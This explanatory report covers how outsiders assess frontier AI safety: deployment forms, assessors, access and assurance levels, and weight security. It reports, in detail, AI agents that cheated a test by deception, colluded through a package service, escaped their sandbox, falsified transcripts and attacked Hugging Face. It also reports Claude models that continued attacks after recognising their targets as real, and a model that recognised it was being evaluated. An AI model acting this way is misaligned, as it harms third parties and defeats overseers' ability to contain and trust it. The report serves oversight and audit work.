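# How outsiders measure and assess the safety of frontier AI deployments

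## What is being assessed, and by whom

In an external assessment of frontier AI, people outside an AI company examine whether the company can safely put a model to use. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current models can do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all build them. The category has no exact boundary. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, chose which models to test using the amount of computing that went into training as a rough guide, since more computing tends to make models more capable. The institute acknowledges that this guide could miss other systems that pose a risk.

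A model by itself only produces text or other output. An AI agent is a model that can also act through a surrounding program, called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools such as a command line or a web browser, passes back the results and prompts it for the next step until it finishes the task or gives up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier tests treated models like chatbots answering a user's question. That was adequate while the worst outcome was a harmful answer. An agent can delete files or break into another computer, so assessors have to watch what it does as well as what it writes.

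### Four forms of deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use, and a launch to the public is only one form of it.

In a public release, anyone can use the model, usually through an app or a programming interface, while the model stays on the developer's servers. The people at risk are the users and anyone they might target. After launch, the developer can still screen requests, close accounts or withdraw the model.

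In a restricted release, the developer picks the users. DeepLearning.AI's *US to evaluate upcoming models* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit vulnerabilities in widely used software. Fewer people can misuse such a model, but everyone else depends on the developer's choice of users and on those users guarding their access. Restricting one company's model may also delay wider access to similar abilities only briefly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on general release, soon reached a similar level of hacking ability in the UK institute's tests, though on a network without active defences.

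Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and retrain it, and the developer cannot filter its use or take it back. This exposes the public to whatever the most determined user can make of the model. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that when it prepared its open-weight gpt-oss models, the main safety question was whether an attacker could retrain them to a dangerous level of ability in biology or hacking. In its 2025 hacking tests, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months, and it has since measured a smaller gap. The institute adds that this does not show whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

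Internal deployment is use by the developer, often before the public knows that the model exists. Staff use agents to write code and run experiments. Outside customers can't misuse the model, but the company's own systems are still at risk, as are people the model can reach through them, who have no way of knowing this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during internal deployment, long before release. For example, a model with the wrong aims might tamper with the training of its successor.

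### Five claims inside one

No single test measures safety. The claim "this deployment is safe" breaks down into five smaller claims, and outsiders can test each of them:

1. Capability: the model cannot do the harm in question.
2. Safeguards: if it can, other measures stop people from using it that way. These include training the model to refuse, filters on what goes in and out, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring.
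3. Behaviour: the model does not pursue harm itself.
4. Containment: the developer can keep the dangerous ability within the limits it has set, whether a person or the model is trying to get past them.
5. Correction: someone will notice a failure and put it right in time.

The other four claims hardly matter for that particular harm if the capability claim is true. Once it is false, protection against that harm depends entirely on those four, which cover different routes to it.

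*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute on December 1, describes how two OpenAI models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, the best result had been on a far easier target. By the institute's count, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts. The claim that models lack the capability to cause this kind of harm is therefore false.

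The safeguards claim may still be true. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect public use, where the safeguards are on. If a criminal asked the public version to attack a hospital, it might refuse, or the criminal might lose the account. To find out, testers have to leave the safeguards on and try to get round them.

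Even if criminals fail to misuse the model, it could still cause harm without them. OpenAI learned this in July 2026, with models other than Astra, while measuring how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how the models instead hacked the infrastructure around the test, got out, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to, so a safeguard against malicious customers would not have applied. The behaviour claim and the containment claim both failed here, but they can fail separately. If the test environment had held, the same behaviour would have been an alarming laboratory result with no victim.

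Correcting the problem did not go smoothly either. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more damage.

Developers' own policies link the first two claims through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how a company usually tests first whether a model has crossed a threshold and, if it has, adds protective measures and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model can meet OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, "Critical", in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many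 well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said of the forthcoming Astra that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time", and it stepped up the testing of its safeguards and security controls before it was sure whether the model had crossed the threshold.

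### The assessors

The AI Security Institute, the larger of the two main government assessors, tests leading models before and after launch, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its weaker US counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by autumn 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes a tiny division with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials have recently had to report informally to a White House office.

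METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete, and assesses whether companies could lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. SecureBio works on biological risk and developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI has used as outside evidence on its models. Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for finding and explaining unexpected behaviour in models.

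Commercial firms do similar work for a fee. Irregular specialises in hacking tests, and the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI has built a test of chemistry risks with the US center. A newer institute, AVERI, focuses on how outsiders should audit AI companies. It started in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Rating panels are groups of experts who grade companies against each other. The best-known panel works on the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

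People disagree about how independent these assessors are. OpenAI offers to pay every outside assessor regardless of the result, and some decline. METR says that it takes no funding from frontier developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the companies. Others responded that the research community has always been small and that former employees of the developers are well suited to the job. Both views could be right. Money is only part of the problem, because testing depends on companies choosing to cooperate, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes, and an assessor who loses a company's goodwill may also lose access to its model.

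### Testing, reviewing, auditing and grading

News reports tend to call all of this work "testing", but assessors do four rather different things.

Testing a model means running it and recording what happens. The UK institute's methods include automatically graded questions, hacking exercises for agents, sessions in which specialists probe the model by hand, and studies that compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports typical results. On the hard problems in one of Irregular's hacking suites, the success rate was 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39% for Astra, and neither model solved any problem in the top tier, "Elite".

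An assessor who reviews an argument examines the developer's own tests and the reasoning that leads from them to a conclusion. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss. Retraining the models to be as dangerous as possible took computing and expertise that few outsiders have, so the company showed assessors its methods and results and asked for recommendations. It adopted some and explained why it rejected others. A review takes far fewer resources than repeating the work and can reveal that a test measures the wrong thing, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that it will not catch a mistake in how the developer ran the test.

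An audit of a company examines the whole organisation rather than one model, including what AI it runs internally, who monitors the agents, and how it responds to alarms. The first large example is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents at these companies could launch a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any person knowing about it or allowing it, and whether they might have a reason and a chance to do so. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very robust. The terms favoured the companies, since any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its confidential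 information.

The AI Safety Index bases its grades on public evidence. For outside testing before release, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) collects what each company has disclosed about who tested which version of a model, and on what terms. Companies can't block this kind of assessment by refusing access, because it doesn't require any. But the panel sees mainly what companies have chosen to publish, so a firm with good practices and poor documentation will look worse than it is, and a firm with poor practices and good documentation can look better.

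A test of the hacking model can establish a lot about its capability and safeguards, and something about its behaviour. Containment and correction depend on the developer's staff, monitoring and procedures, so an assessor with access only to the model cannot judge them. This is the main argument for company-wide audits, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than assessments of a single model at its launch.

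### A short history

Outside testing of frontier models took shape with GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023 after letting outsiders, including the team that later became METR, examine early versions. That year the UK government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, which it described as the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI, and later turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The United States founded a counterpart, which had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI by August 2024. Both bodies dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, the British one becoming the AI Security Institute in February and the American one becoming CAISI in June. For most of this period, outsiders assessed one model at a time, shortly before its release. METR's report on four companies, published in May 2026, departed from that pattern, and the Hugging Face attack two months later made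 it much easier to explain why assessments should look beyond single models before release. On August 26 METR published an investigation of the attack alongside OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In September leading developers promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these fall short of the promise.

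## What a developer must be able to do to contain a dangerous capability

Containing a dangerous capability depends more on the company than on the model. Judging by what went wrong at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026, a developer must be able to do seven things, and an outsider can ask for evidence of each.

### The seven competences

The developer has to know what a model can do before anyone, including staff, uses it, because this determines how strong every other precaution must be. Good evidence would be dated test results showing that the company measured dangerous abilities before the first internal use, not just before launch. However, a test of hacking ability may itself be the model's first dangerous use. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic accepts that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other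 system that runs the model.

The developer must also be able to protect the weights from theft, because a thief could run the model as freely as if the developer had published it. A policy document is weak evidence of this protection. Better evidence would be the number of people and automated accounts that can reach the weights, and a report from an independent team that tried to steal them. RAND, a US research organisation, studied how the nuclear, chemical and healthcare sectors enforce security standards and concluded that written requirements are only one of four essentials, along with capable leadership and institutions, checks on compliance, and enforcement.

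The company must also isolate the environments in which it trains and tests models. It usually does this with a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside testers who work with reduced safeguards. By default the sandbox has no internet access, and testers verify this before every evaluation. They also let the model try to break out under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. A record of such an attempt, on exactly the configuration of the real run, is better evidence of isolation than a network diagram, which shows only what the engineers intended.

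Limits on who may use which capability have to apply inside the company as well as to customers. Hacking tests require a version of the model with reduced cyber safeguards, and some outside partners use such versions for defensive work. An assessor should be able to see who has access to these versions, who approved that access and when it ends. The assessor should then try a forbidden request from an ordinary account. Staff can also bypass the limits by accident, for example by running agents with weaker protections. Anthropic is building controls to prevent its employees from doing this.

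Companies usually monitor internal use by having other AI models read what the agents write and do, and alert a person when something looks wrong. METR examined this in its audit of four companies. The most useful figure is coverage, meaning what share of all runs, including training and testing, the company checks and how soon. An assessor could also plant a harmless run that imitates an attack and time the response.

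Some failures will get past all of this, so the developer has to detect them and tell the people affected. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. A log is most informative if it includes near misses and records how long the company took to discover each event and then to warn any victims. An empty log is weak evidence of safety, because a company that cannot detect incidents would have one too.

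The developer must also be able to withdraw the model or shut it down. This requires a list of every running copy, a tool that stops them, and a named person who may use it at any hour without first getting the chief executive's approval. A timed drill would be convincing evidence if the assessor chose when it happened.

### Two published yardsticks

The best-known measure of weight security comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al.). The report defines five security levels, each by the kind of attacker a system at that level could probably stop.

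| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state-level institutions, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same institutions, when the theft is a top priority for them |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the testing firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct routes of attack. The report estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one, so an outsider can use the levels by picking an attacker and asking whether the defences would hold.

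But the levels cover only the theft of weights. A company could reach SL5 and still give the model to the wrong customer, or let the model use the company's own test servers to attack someone. The levels also leave out the ideas behind a model, which a rival could pick up from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later added five parallel levels for protecting those ideas.

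Developers don't publicly state which security level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. Anthropic's account of its security work in August 2026 does not give a level either, but it describes measures such as cutting the number of accounts with standing access to the weights and blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. A company could not adopt SL5 quickly, because it requires buildings and hardware that take years to plan.

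Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, examines the organisation instead. Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity unless its builders solve very hard technical problems first. He wrote the document in 2017 for a researcher who had asked what a good project to build artificial general intelligence would look like. He grades projects from "token" through "improving" and "adequate" to "excellent", and "adequate" is already a severe standard:

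- Trustworthy command: everyone up to the board understands the danger, and the board would not object if the technical leaders stood ready to erase the disks should it suddenly try to give the AI away.
- Closure: everyone on the project accepts secrecy, and staff see only what they need.
- Operational security: a major government could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort. The code runs in a guarded room with no outside connection, and staff pass the kind of screening that governments use for security clearances.
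- Common good commitment: the project has an explicit long-term commitment to humanity's interests, and puts avoiding harm ahead of doing everything that seems like a good idea.
- Alignment mindset: the technical lead can invent new ways of keeping the AI's aims safe, and has the power to insist on them.
- Resources: the project is two years ahead of everyone else, so it can afford to be careful.

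The list covers who could overrule the safety measures from above, which RAND's levels do not address. It leaves out customers, misuse, monitoring and incident response, because Yudkowsky had in mind a closed project building one system, not a company that sells access to the public. Much of the list is also hard to audit. For example, he wrote of alignment mindset that success "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", a close colleague. That does not help an assessor who trusts neither of them. No leading developer publicly claims to meet the six standards, and it is hard to see how one could while serving customers from commercial data centres and racing several rivals of similar strength.

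Neither yardstick has a grade for keeping a model inside its test environment, where the failures of 2026 began.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off the cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so containment depended almost entirely on the test environment. Each agent's sandbox was supposed to cut it off from the public internet and from other agents. The agents got out through an internal service that let them install software packages.

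*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the main outside account. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on July 7. On July 8 some found they could leave each other messages through the package service. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

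The agents were trying to cheat on the test. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 93% of the tasks being discussed on the message board. Agents with such tasks worked out the expected answers within hours, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained them. They therefore put a great deal of effort into passing this nonexistent check by deception, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

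The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from July 11 to July 13, when Hugging Face shut the agents out. By then they had run code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on July 29. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, planned to spend two days at the company but stayed for six, over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, it supplied many more, and they finished with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They also talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, though they used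 about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search the company's systems themselves.

Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' behaviour too charitably. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule that out.

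The evidence left several questions open. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications that the investigators found were obvious, small-scale experiments, but the investigators may have missed more skilful ones. They also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, or whether those agents would otherwise have managed to cheat the test.

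Because of its terms, the investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Nor did it cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether the planned repairs would be enough. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing apart from the removals they mention. They also disclose that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

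The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but little evidence of how competent OpenAI is at containing them. To judge that, outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI itself. In its technical report, OpenAI is fairly frank about the warnings it missed. On May 26 an internal team noticed agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity brought down the package service, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

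OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. When Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on July 20, a day after a separate alarm.

Isolation failed here, but OpenAI had already had six weeks of warning, so the failures in monitoring internal use and responding to incidents matter at least as much. Shutting the model down also took time. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after the July 19 alarm, and by July 23 its staff had reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down. On July 29 they found another version and shut that down too.

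OpenAI calls the episode an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. It points out that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the dangerous actions, and says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim about monitoring may well be true, but a developer can more easily catch an incident it has already studied, and in June a person received an alarm and let the run continue. A new rule addresses that mistake more directly by expecting staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI has also promised to clarify who decides on pauses and shutdowns, though its plan refers to teams and names no individual.

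### The open connection at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. All three occurred in test environments that Irregular supplied. The models had instructions to capture a hidden piece of data from a fictional target, and Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, so the models did not have to escape from the test environments to reach real systems.

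The three models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its reasoning in all four runs shows that it recognised the system as real, but it never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that the attack might be real, then convinced itself that it was not. An internal research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

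Isolation again failed first, this time because of a simple configuration error that neither company had checked for. Monitoring and detection also failed, since about three months passed between the first incident and its discovery. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. Anthropic did better at stopping. It halted all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and notified Irregular and the three organisations four days later.

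In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. On August 31, it described them as a failure of operational security and also as two alignment problems: the models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm for a narrow task. The later explanation fits the evidence better, because Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic also admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since added a monitor that can block an escape attempt before it happens, and it now asks testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they set it.

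Developers cannot always contain a model by cutting off its internet access. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so containing it depended on monitoring it and stopping it in time.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search in September raised Anthropic's own count to four, all in tests from the same partner. The article calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, which seems right. Irregular helped write RAND's security levels, which shows that expertise in protecting weights does not guarantee a sealed test environment. But the developer chooses the supplier and hands over a model with its safeguards off, so the developer is also responsible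 for checking the supplier's work.

In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service after Irregular inadvertently left internet access open, Fortune (2026) reported. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered the unnamed company's internal systems, according to press reports. Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, and that it involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack, Shepparton News reported. Meta told the BBC that it was investigating and would publish more once it had established the facts, according to *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026).

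Isolation clearly failed at Meta too, but that first statement had too little detail to show what else failed. On August 7, US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to question the company's sandboxing, its ability to detect unusual behaviour in real time, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

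## What outsiders are allowed to see, and what that lets them conclude

Access limits what an outside assessor can conclude, especially when a test finds nothing. An assessor who gets a model to write a working cyberattack through the public app has shown that the model can write one. If the assessor fails, the cause may be the model, the filters around it or the test itself, and telling these apart usually takes deeper access.

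### One result under two kinds of access

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a model can help an untrained person through a difficult step in making a biological weapon. The assessor makes 3,000 attempts to get useful help and gets none.

In the first case, the assessor had two weeks of access through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on the developer's servers, and the developer left its filters on. If something never happens in n independent attempts, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which here means below 0.1%. This bound applies only to this version, behind these filters, given prompts like these. The model may have been able to answer but refused, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the assessor may have asked badly. The assessor can conclude that the product resisted these attempts, but not that the model lacks the ability. The result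 therefore offers little reassurance about users who get round the filters or thieves who steal the weights.

In the second case, the assessor had a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The filters were also off, so neither filters nor trained refusals can explain the failure. The assessor could also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). Fine-tuning on similar, solved problems can bring out knowledge that ordinary prompting misses or that the model holds back. If the model still fails, it most likely lacks the ability. This is real evidence for the capability claim, though someone with better training examples or more computing power might still succeed.

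If a model fails a task with its safeguards on but succeeds with them off, the failure is evidence that the safeguards work. An assessor who has to judge both capability and safeguards needs access to the model with and without them.

### What each kind of access adds

Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch. An assessor can describe what customers will get by testing the final version, but results from an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved during training, may no longer hold after further training. Google reported very minor changes of this kind to Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Earlier checkpoints are still worth testing because they can show when a dangerous ability or habit appeared. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier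 in development. This argument is convincing for the unreleased research model behind most of the agents, but less so for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

Many outsiders see only a model's outputs, while some also see its written reasoning, which can change how they interpret a good result. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform: high scores might lead to the removal of its abilities or block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. Apollo could not have known from the answers alone to treat the result with caution.

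*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains what assessors gain from deeper access to a model. Log-probabilities, which record how likely the model considered each piece of text, help an assessor estimate the chance of a rare answer. Without them, an assessor who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of missing one that comes up once in 10,000. Activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, can reveal internal patterns associated with lying. Without them, an assessor will find it very hard to rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, because nobody can try every input. An assessor who holds the weights can be sure which model is being tested, while one who uses an API has to trust that the developer has connected the right one. Without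 permission to fine-tune, an assessor cannot tell how dangerous an open-weight model would become if someone retrained it.

An assessor's conclusions depend on information about the model as well as access to it. Details of the training data can show whether a model solved a test problem or might have memorised the answer. Without those details, a high score does not establish skill. Internal test results let an assessor check whether a company has published only the favourable ones. In 2025 OpenAI gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results, which was helpful but left METR relying on OpenAI's word. An assessor also needs usage records, which show what systems the company runs, to rule out a riskier one it has not disclosed.

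Assessors can use more of this access when they have more time. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, assessors can find obvious weaknesses using existing tests, but usually can't build new tests or rerun those that failed. So they can't be confident that a poor score reflects the model rather than a badly adapted test.

A larger computing budget can have a similar effect. When the UK's AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 10 million in its simulated networks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. An assessor with a large budget can estimate what a well-funded attacker could achieve, but if the budget runs out while scores are still rising, the estimate is only a lower bound.

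Outsiders can conclude more from an assessment when the assessors are free to publish. If assessors can report whatever they find, their silence about a serious problem is some evidence that they found none. If the developer writes the only public summary, readers cannot rule out that the developer omitted something.

### Three proposed levels of access

Companies describe outsiders' access so differently that it is hard to compare. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose three levels of access and relate them to an EU code's requirement of "appropriate" access.

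Access Level 1 (AL1) is "black-box" access, in which the assessor sees what goes into the model and what comes out. The assessor can also use earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only version, read the model's written reasoning, and switch filters off. The developer supplies basic facts about the training data, the model's standing instructions, and a description of the safeguards and how well they perform. The assessor has at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues consider this level suitable for minor updates and models that pose little risk.

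AL2, or "grey-box" access, adds fine-tuning without filters, log-probabilities, and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests. It is meant for models with a significant jump in ability. AL3, or "white-box" access, adds activations, full internal test reports, and a detailed breakdown of the training data, and gives assessors more than 20 business days. It would suit cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result of the outside assessment. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external assessor had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, but they thought companies could clearly provide AL2.

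A company can give outsiders different levels of each kind of access, but one kind does not fully replace another. Even with a complete description of the training data, outsiders could not easily find a backdoor from the model's outputs alone.

The labels are not settled either. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but moves raw reasoning from the first to the second. A company that claims to offer "AL1" should therefore list what that level includes.

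### Four proposed levels of assurance

Access levels describe what a developer shares with outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Each level builds on the access of the one before, and the scope of the audit gradually widens from one system to the whole company.

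| Level | Duration and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; API access to several versions, written reasoning and some internal information | In three weeks, auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Undisclosed systems, practice that differs from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
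| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, sample logs, records of decisions and computing use, staff interviews | Auditors repeated the company's own tests successfully and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has not hidden any training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
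| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | The company is respecting a limit on computing, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, compromised hardware supplies |

The levels widen this way because good evidence about one system can mislead people about the company as a whole. Auditors may examine a well-behaved flagship product while staff use a riskier model internally, as the Hugging Face attack showed. A company may also change a filter or give a model a new tool after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when such a change is important enough. They also want auditors to count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as auditors in other fields do.

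They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the best that existing practice had achieved, AAL-3 at least very difficult, and AAL-4 infeasible. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out or promote such audits, including METR, Apollo and AVERI, so they have an interest in the outcome. But the scale is useful partly because it shows the weakness of their own current work, since auditors at AAL-1 take most of what the company tells them on trust.

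### What companies granted before recent releases

The Future of Life Institute's index gives these terms for four leading models, based on evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a company survey.

| Model | Deepest access disclosed | Longest continuous access | Who can publish the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Unreleased checkpoints, with full written reasoning for tests of behaviour | Not disclosed | Assessors, after company review; Anthropic also published a summary |
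| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Helpful-only model, with written reasoning where needed; early checkpoints and final candidates | Two to three weeks | Assessors, with approval for pre-release findings; OpenAI decides what enters its own report |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Model with relevant filters off | Two to three weeks | Google, in its own summary |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Helpful-only model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

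The survey also listed two deeper forms of access: fine-tuning without safety checks, and direct access to activations or weights. OpenAI, Google and Meta, the three companies that answered this question, selected neither. So by their own account, no outsider had the fine-tuning access described in the second case above before these releases. All three also limited how many requests assessors could make, though the limits were higher than those for ordinary customers.

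Even the longest periods fall short of AL1, since 20 business days is four weeks. The periods had not become longer either. In its previous index, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had given the same two to three weeks for GPT-5 in 2025, while Google had given three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic gave the UK institute and Apollo at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4 but did not name the assessors, and its documentation for Grok 4.1 did not specify any outside testing.

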